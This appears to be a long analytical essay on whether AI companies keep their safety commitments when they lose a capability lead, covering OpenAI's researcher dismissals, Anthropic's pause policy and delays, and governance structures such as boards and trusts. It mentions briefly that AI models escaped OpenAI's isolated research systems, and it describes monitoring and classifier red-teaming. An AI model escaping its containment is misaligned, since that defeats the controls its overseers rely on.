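OpenAI's tightening coincided with a dispute over three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported their dismissal on 1 October 2026. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

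*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes the three researchers' account of their dismissal, which they gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company's response. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged it to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

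OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared or which rule they had broken. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an outside investigation. METR had already published a detailed report on the incident in late August, so OpenAI had not shut the investigators out entirely.

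We can't count the dismissals as a breach of a safety commitment without the underlying evidence. They are also weak evidence about the effect of losing a lead, because both companies had made similar dismissals before they were overtaken. OpenAI fired two other safety researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, when its models were the most capable or close to it, and one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, likewise disputed its reasons. Google's dismissal of Mitchell also involved confidential files, and Google was a leader in AI research at the time.

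### Why did OpenAI tighten its rules?

Anthropic's lead on revenue is the least convincing explanation for OpenAI's tightening. A trailing company might compete by becoming more trustworthy, and business customers may have wanted that, but OpenAI didn't give this reason. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company later described its pauses as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI was also still near the front on capability, so it had not lost its lead on every measure.

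The security failures explain the timing and content of the changes much better. OpenAI isolated its research systems after models had escaped them, extended monitoring to activity it had previously missed, and paused training in September on the day of a new failure. OpenAI's own progress also mattered. It said in August that Astra was not involved in the July incident, but Astra's possible Critical rating would have triggered stricter controls even without that incident.

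Legal exposure probably reinforced these reasons. OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices met new rules in California and the European Union. The California law makes it risky for a large developer to ignore its own published safety framework. But that law had applied since January, and OpenAI made its most expensive changes only after July. The incident could have increased both its legal risk and its technical concern, so the two motives are hard to separate from then on.

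OpenAI's competitive position may still have affected how far its response went. A company with a long lead might have paused training for longer, and one that was far behind might have released GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was in neither position, and the failures were too public to ignore. Keeping the new rules would be a harder test if a rival had a clearly better model and there had been no recent incident like those that led to the rules.

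## What has Anthropic done behind its rivals and ahead of them?

Anthropic's position changed in the opposite direction from Google's and OpenAI's. It made its best-known safety promises while it was well behind on users, revenue and public models. By November 2026 it was first on revenue, newly raised capital and the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic became more careful in some respects but not others as it rose, so its record only partly supports the idea that lacking a lead makes a company careless.

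### The first chatbot and the frontier

By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude. The company used Claude for safety research but did not release it, partly because it worried that a release would speed up the AI race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won much of the audience that Claude might have had. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had shrunk.

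Anthropic had not promised to delay its chatbot, and doing so probably cost it a lot of money. But the delay ended for much the same reason as Google's caution, because a rival had released a chatbot first. If Anthropic wanted to avoid starting a race, waiting longer would have achieved little once ChatGPT was out.

Around this time, some outsiders came to believe that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ruben Bloom of the discussion site LessWrong, who remembers hearing this from Anthropic employees in 2022. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, concedes that most of the evidence is private, and many Anthropic employees dispute his account. Anthropic did push the frontier later, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet took first place on the Epoch index in June 2024.

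Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic did nothing to correct this understanding, though it should have known that people were relying on it when they chose jobs and decided whether to support the company. He doesn't insist that there was a strict promise. Without a published text, nobody can show that Anthropic breached a commitment, but the episode explains why some people distrusted its later commitments.

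### What the promise to pause achieved

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant AI Safety Level (ASL). ASLs are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable.

The policy always allowed for revisions, and it had exceptions for emergencies and, from 2024, for cases where rivals were careless. But employees described it as firm. When a critic complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Habryka says employees claimed more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company the way Ulysses was tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song.

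The policy had its clearest effect in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop them. OpenAI had the top model on the Epoch index at the time, so Anthropic kept a demanding if-then commitment while it was behind. Eight days earlier, though, it had made the commitment a little easier to meet by narrowing the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by some employees with access to systems that handle model weights.

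### Dropping the promise

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if rivals did not. It gave three main reasons. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so their results were weak grounds for persuading anyone else to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

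Kaplan put more weight on competition in the remark about rivals "blazing ahead", which Semafor also reported. Yet Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful companies carried on, "has not yet arisen". Publicly, the three main developers were level on capability.

Anthropic may have been ahead in private. Amodei later said that it first had its Mythos-class models, a large step up in ability, in February, the same month it rewrote its policy. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described the resulting lead as several months long. Anthropic had presumably drafted much of the new policy before it knew how good those models were, so the two events may be unrelated. But the timing rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that Anthropic dropped its promise because a rival had pulled ahead. Anthropic dropped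 it in case a rival did so later.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, defended it mainly as a fix for a badly designed policy. He argued that a public target changes a company's behaviour if it is ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 classifiers were such a target. They needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy got those teams to cooperate. He did not think the higher levels were achievable targets. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to be secure against governments by then without pausing development, perhaps for years. He expected that a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He could imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but doubted that anyone could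 specify them in advance.

One later result supports Karnofsky's point about achievable targets. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its weapons classifiers more effectively than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company, by its own assessment, met this goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of the target date of 1 January 2027. Meeting it did not require Anthropic to delay a model, so the result doesn't show whether the company would keep a non-binding goal that required a delay.

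Many of the critics didn't want Anthropic to go back to the old policy. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted people to hold the company accountable for a promise that others had relied on. Mowshowitz preferred an open retreat to a silent one, but argued that the retreat would make future agreements between companies harder to trust. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, accepted that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be.

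Anthropic openly weakened the policy. This did not breach the written policy, because Anthropic had reserved the right to revise it and announced the revision before doing anything the old version forbade. The employees who called the policy binding had overstated what it committed Anthropic to. Their assurances made it easier for safety-minded people to work at Anthropic or support it, and Anthropic kept that benefit after dropping the promise.

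### Holding back models while ahead

Anthropic's Mythos-class models were unusually good at exploiting flaws in software. Until June 2026, Anthropic let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them, then released them generally once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

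Amodei's estimate calls for some caution because he gave it while answering a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, in a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. Outsiders can't tell how much revenue Anthropic lost. But it did wait four months, and its February policy had no threshold for hacking ability that would have required it to. Anthropic therefore held back a valuable product voluntarily while it was ahead, even though it had just dropped its best-known promise. The restriction could not keep the ability scarce for long, and by October Anthropic judged that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

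Anthropic announced a second delay on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It postponed pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

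*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that build and run the models. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following them. This could set Anthropic back more than the delay, because it also takes people away from every later model.

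*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a third, smaller measure, an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei has suggested that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's trial is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

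### How much did the November delay cost?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to be less than a month ahead when its models become too powerful to control reliably. On that estimate, Anthropic would lose first place if it paused for six weeks at the most dangerous point.

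The delay may have set Anthropic back less than it appears to have. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so a gap in pre-training is plausible, though outsiders can't check. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, so Anthropic could slow down and lose less ground than usual. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader also has more reason to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same.

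Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, or roughly $105 billion at its listing valuation. One morning's trading can't show whether investors admired the caution, thought a six-week wait was trivial or were reacting to something else. Still, the rise is evidence against Hermle and Leicht's prediction that investors would resist costly safety commitments. Anthropic had also just completed its record share sale, so it could wait when a company struggling to raise funds could not.

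### The case that Anthropic speeds up the race

Anthropic's critics think these delays are small compared with how much it accelerates AI. Their main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its listing, some arguing that it had pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, where Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute published a similar condemnation.

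In August, Anthropic stated in a public risk report that early indicators showed its progress speeding up "by less than a factor of 2". METR read the unredacted report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is double the ordinary rate of progress, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 mattered. At 1.97, a company falls short by about 11 days of ordinary progress over a year, and nobody can measure research progress that finely. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

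Anthropic's public wording was literally true, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was. This is a significant fault because Anthropic had offered greater openness about risk when it gave up the promise to pause. It defended its redactions in METR's later, broader assessment as a way to avoid helping other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, and it applies most to the leading company, since rivals have the most to learn from it. As a result, outsiders get less evidence about the developer whose progress matters most.

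### Does Anthropic now have a duty to delay?

On 9 November, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the research threshold. The next day, in an amended filing for its share sale, it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Both statements can be true because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

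The threshold itself had changed by August, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated version among the changes to the policy. In February, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic now compares its pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI, among other baselines. That pace is probably harder to double than the old average, but Anthropic can now declare the threshold met based on a forecast.

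Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to delay. Appendix A of its policy requires Anthropic to delay while in the lead only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. The November determination largely establishes the first condition, since the policy uses the same doubling test to define a highly capable model. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them, so it could argue that none is imminent.

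The condition about competitors is much harder to satisfy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index in late October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #192*). Anthropic has led it only since November, with OpenAI close behind. Rankings of released models are also weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI and Google are automating their own research. Anthropic probably lacks clear evidence that both are far from a similar threshold, so the duty is probably not in force.

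The commitment may have narrowly missed applying. According to Amodei, Anthropic had a lead of several months in the spring but no model that met the threshold. In November it had a model that did, but the size of its lead was in doubt.

Anthropic does not appear to have said whether it considers the duty in force. It wrote in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement by 12 November. A week later, Techkoll repeated a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. That report probably refers to the same determination. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

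Amodei presented the six-week delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard. If the duty did apply, Anthropic could not resume just because six weeks had passed.

Some of Anthropic's plans for this threshold don't depend on what its rivals do. For example, it intends to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and misconduct by staff or AI systems. It has also promised a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That policy would be a natural place for Anthropic to say whether it believes it is in the lead.

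### Has there been a race to the top?

Anthropic justifies competing on the grounds that it makes its rivals safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the race to the top. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and competition for staff and customers pushes them to match its practices. When recruits tell Amodei that a practice attracted them, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to show they would fit in.

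The benefit has to outweigh the danger of adding another competitor. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that four developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, which makes the total risk 34.4 percent. If a fifth joins with a risk of 5 percent, its example must reduce each rival's risk to about 8.8 percent to bring the total back to 34.4 percent. If the newcomer also has a 10 percent risk, it must reduce each rival's to about 7.6 percent. These figures leave out any harm from speeding up the field, which Amodei accepts is a side effect of being ahead.

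Rivals have done similar things to Anthropic in several cases, but each has another possible explanation.

| Practice | Anthropic's position on capability | What rivals did | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework, September 2023 | Behind | OpenAI published one within three months and Google DeepMind within eight | Governments were asking for such policies |
| Used classifiers against biological weapons, May 2025 | Behind | Some companies built similar ones | Their own models were becoming more dangerous |
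| Published regular risk reports, from February 2026 | Level | Meta promised risk reports in April 2026 | New laws required more disclosure |
| Delayed training, November 2026 | Ahead on one index | OpenAI had already paused some training in August and September | OpenAI was responding to its own security failures |

Safety frameworks are the best evidence for Amodei's claim, and Anthropic counts them as a success. *Two Anthropics* raises the objection that companies facing the same regulatory pressure would have adopted similar policies anyway. The timing partly supports this, since Google DeepMind published its framework just before the Seoul summit. But Anthropic had already shown what such a policy could look like, and its rivals' versions used the same basic structure of capability thresholds and matching safeguards. Anthropic probably led its rivals to adopt frameworks sooner and influenced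 their form, even if government pressure would eventually have produced something similar. CA23, who is mostly critical of Anthropic's strategy, also thinks the company has probably improved some competitors' practices.

Other practices have given rivals an advantage. Amodei says that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this to win customers from Anthropic. The less cautious company gains, at least among customers whose legitimate work the safeguards obstruct. The promise to pause also had limited success. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their versions too. Anthropic did not start that retreat, as OpenAI had loosened its framework ten months before Anthropic rewrote its own.

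Amodei argues that the race to the top works from behind but works better for the leading company. The cases only weakly support the idea that leading helps. Anthropic's most widely copied practice dates from when it was behind on capability, users and revenue, and it has been ahead too briefly to show that leading gives it more influence. The company that was behind on revenue also moved first on pausing training.

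Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could pursue the race to the top from second or joint first place, and that by also racing for the lead it encourages others to do both. The first point is convincing, though a company far behind might struggle to attract the staff and customers that Amodei's mechanism relies on. If a close second influences safety practices nearly as much as the leader does, a safety-focused company has little reason to fight for first place to gain influence, and a weak excuse for abandoning those practices if it falls to second.

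## Can an unusual board, trust or charter hold a company to its promises?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all rewritten safety promises that their own managers made. Founders of several AI companies expected pressure to do so and tried to place some power outside the managers' control, in a non-profit board, a trust or a charter with a public purpose. To judge whether such a structure will restrain a company that is falling behind its competitors, it helps to ask who appoints the directors, who can amend the rules, who can sue to enforce them, and who supplies the money and staff the company depends on.

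Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, but the right to appoint directors gives little control if somebody else can amend the charter to remove it. US law also lets few people sue directors who neglect their duties. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains that usually only a non-profit's directors and the state attorney general can sue over its purpose. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the public benefit, which excludes the people it is supposed to help. Even when shareholders do sue, courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest.

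### How a company drifts from its purpose

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder plans to raise a company's profits by polluting, and offers a shareholder $10 more than their shares are worth. The shareholder would give up $100 to prevent the pollution if the decision were theirs alone. But if their choice has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing the offer is worth about 10 cents to them, so they sell. Directors who expect such a bid may start polluting first, to deter the bidder and keep their jobs.

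Hart and Zingales suggested protecting a company's purpose by taking power from shareholders, for example with unequal voting rights or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly that, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. An AI company pays its employees, and sometimes its suppliers of computing power, partly in shares that could become extremely valuable. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as investors do, and can cripple the company by leaving or switching off its servers.

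When a company loses its lead, its investors and staff gain power over it. Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier sections, needs to raise $10 billion. If investors value Alder at $100 billion before they put the money in, they get 9 percent of the company. If a rival's success has cut that value to $30 billion, they get 25 percent, and they are in a better position to ask for board seats or a new charter. Alder's staff, whose shares have lost value, may leave for the rival. The directors are legally free to refuse the investors' terms, but they will probably accept if the alternative is running out of money.

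### DeepMind's bid for independence

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had since spent years negotiating for the kind of legal structure non-profit groups use, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year, and DeepMind stayed a subsidiary.

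DeepMind was not behind at the time. It was among the most admired AI laboratories in the world, and its AlphaFold system had recently made a breakthrough in predicting protein shapes. But Google owned it, appointed its directors and paid for its research. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debt that year. Founders who have already sold their company and depend on the buyer's money have very little bargaining power, however good their research is.

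DeepMind's failure to gain independence mattered once Google fell behind, because an independent DeepMind could have refused a merger. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI group, to speed up its AI work.

### OpenAI's five days in November

OpenAI's non-profit board had strong legal powers. It answered to no shareholders, chose its own members, and controlled the profit-making subsidiary. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

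The employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares, and some outside investors were pulling out of such deals and considering valuing their own stakes at zero. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its valuation a year earlier. Microsoft had supplied much of its investment as computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut it off.

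*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the crisis as a probable example of drift led by superstakeholders, but acknowledges that this is speculation. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said the board had acted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. But OpenAI reported in March 2024 that an outside law firm had found that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, so the crisis is not evidence of a board trying to enforce a particular safety promise. It does show that a board with full legal authority can lose when staff and a supplier act together against it.

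OpenAI had the top model on the Epoch index throughout, so losing a lead played no part in the episode. If anything, OpenAI's success gave its employees more bargaining power, because their shares were worth a great deal and a rich company was ready to hire them all. Employees of a struggling company might have fought less hard to get their chief executive back.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit would own a large stake but no longer have control. Investors had a strong interest in some kind of change because OpenAI had capped their returns, at up to 100 times their money for the earliest investors. A $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank in March 2025 could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year. At that point OpenAI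 had the most users and was close to first on capability. A leader with enormous computing bills can therefore face the same kind of terms as a company that has fallen behind.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had legal authority over the non-profit's assets. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October. The OpenAI Foundation received 26 percent of the new corporation, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

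OpenAI made several commitments to the two attorneys general in return for their agreement not to object. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model. Its chair may observe the corporation's board meetings but not sit on the board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

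These terms are much stronger than the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh profit against purpose largely as they choose. One weakness is that the same people initially filled both boards, apart from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research on foundation-owned companies, which suggests that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the managers' commercial aims from taking over. OpenAI promised that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the corporation's board, but gave itself a year to meet that commitment.

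Investors also got most of what they wanted, because the new corporation has ordinary shares without the old limit on profits. OpenAI therefore kept its commitment to non-profit control but openly gave up its commitment to limit profits.

Elon Musk, who had helped to fund the non-profit, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its mission. Delaware doesn't let donors enforce a non-profit's duties, so Musk relied on other claims, such as promises he said the founders had made to him. He owned a competing company, xAI, which made him an awkward representative of the public interest. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case went on. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, observes that Musk and Altman fought over the future of AI through the law of charities and companies, without asking Congress to decide. An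 attorney general is better placed than a rival to bring such a case, but may lack the time or the political will.

xAI's own legal status disappeared with far less noise. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's rough equivalent of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its purpose. xAI had made no announcement, so the change went largely unnoticed for 15 months. The company had trailed its rivals from the start and had no lead to lose. The likelier lesson is that a public purpose in a charter means little when the people who control the votes no longer want it there.

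### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Ordinary shareholder votes decide the other three, and the seven co-founders have held a majority of those votes since the stock market listing in November 2026.

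They hold it through an unusual set of shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out in October.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9 percent of the general vote, between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
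| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |

Classes F and T consist of a single share each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. If most of them can't agree how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the share lapses Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups elected in different years, which slows a hostile takeover. Two funds helped to remove Danone's chief executive, but an activist fund could not do the same at Anthropic without the support of the founders or the trust.

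The trust has not always had the board majority it is meant to have. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, one of the four directors elected by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

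### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust described its rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees can amend them with the agreement of the company's board or its stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justified this failsafe in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* on the grounds that the trust is experimental.

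The failsafe alarmed some observers because Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement at the time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that stockholders could overrule the trustees whenever it mattered. Anthropic published the agreement with its October 2026 filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new arrangements as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

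On that reading, outside investors can't abolish the trust by themselves, which gives it real protection. But the people who can abolish it are the ones described as a risk in the superstakeholder argument. Anthropic's employees hold valuable shares, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and their special voting stock disappears if they join a competitor. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so they would personally gain less from a higher share price. But they may believe that falling behind would be bad for the world, and that belief could also lead them to override a cautious trust.

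Anthropic's shareholders gained a stronger right to sue when the company listed. Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue over how directors have balanced profit against purpose if they hold 2 percent of its shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2 percent is $30 billion, whereas $2 million is about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. Only the company and substantial stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, according to its designers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds this odd, because stockholders might sue trustees who hurt profits but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let the company make money unsafely.

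The trustees' powers over safety grew in 2026. Besides commissioning reviews and approving the reviewers, they can judge that Anthropic has cut too much from the public version of a risk report. If the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic must then have outsiders review the report. But the trustees have no veto over the safety policy. The board approves changes after consulting them, and if they object, their remedy is to replace directors. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The trust did not prevent this, but the trustees may well have agreed with the change.

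Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Of its four current members, one runs a health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one used to lead the US central bank, and one teaches physics at Harvard. They are distinguished and independent, but they would probably need expert help to contradict the company's researchers on whether a model is safe. Their power to commission outside reviews therefore matters more than it might appear.

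Anthropic's need for money is the hardest part of the structure to assess. It kept about $117 billion from its share sales in November, compared with $70.7 billion of commitments, mostly for computing, falling due in the year from the end of September. Its business partners have no general votes, but some of their contracts would hurt Anthropic more if it fell behind. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contracts. According to Zinner, Google had $10 billion of conditional funding left to provide after buying shares in November. The chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, at 9 percent interest in normal conditions and 13 percent during a "Breach Period". The higher rate would add $400 million a year in interest on $10 billion of notes.

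If a rival took Anthropic's customers, Anthropic could lose some of its funding at about the time it needed more. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence that a supplier has used these contracts to pressure the company.

### Do guardians help, or only slow things down?

Some scholars think structures like these may do harm. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for taking money from investors who want profit and then letting self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice. The only earlier case they know of is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. According to their abstract on LexBlog, the guardians there hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

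Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and let an independent board look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Several US states sold their Unilever investments in protest. The next year Unilever sold the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream in the territories.

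The Ben & Jerry's case is a useful warning that mission guardians can provoke a company's owner into defeating them, as OpenAI's board provoked its staff. But it is only one case, and Ben & Jerry's guardians could not appoint a majority of Unilever's directors. Mission guardians are also meant to impose some cost on investors, and it would be a worse failure if they did so without improving safety.

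A more modest defence of unusual structures is that they delay a change and make it public, even if they can't prevent it. OpenAI's restructuring supports this. In the ten months between the proposal to end non-profit control and the final agreement, two public officials, former employees and many others had a chance to object, and the agreement differed from the proposal. An ordinary company could have made a similar change with a vote of its board and shareholders.

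Delay may be especially valuable in AI because capability leads are short. A company that needs ten months to loosen its rules may regain the lead before it finishes. But a governance structure can delay only the changes that have to go through it. Altman's opponents on the board lost in five days, and xAI's charter did not bring its change to light, because nobody outside the company had to approve the change or be told about it.

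### Which structures have faced a lost lead?

No unusual board, trust or charter has yet had a full test of whether it can hold a company to its promises after the company loses its lead. DeepMind never gained independence from Google, OpenAI's old board failed while the company was still ahead, and xAI dropped its public benefit corporation status without having had a lead.

Anthropic was behind on most measures when it created the trust in 2023, but the trust could not elect a majority of the board until Anthropic was rising towards first place on revenue and capital. The trustees have not had to choose between a safety promise and money the company urgently needed, and the November share sale makes such a choice less likely for a while. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a weak third quarter compared with its rivals, but its revenue still grew by almost half.

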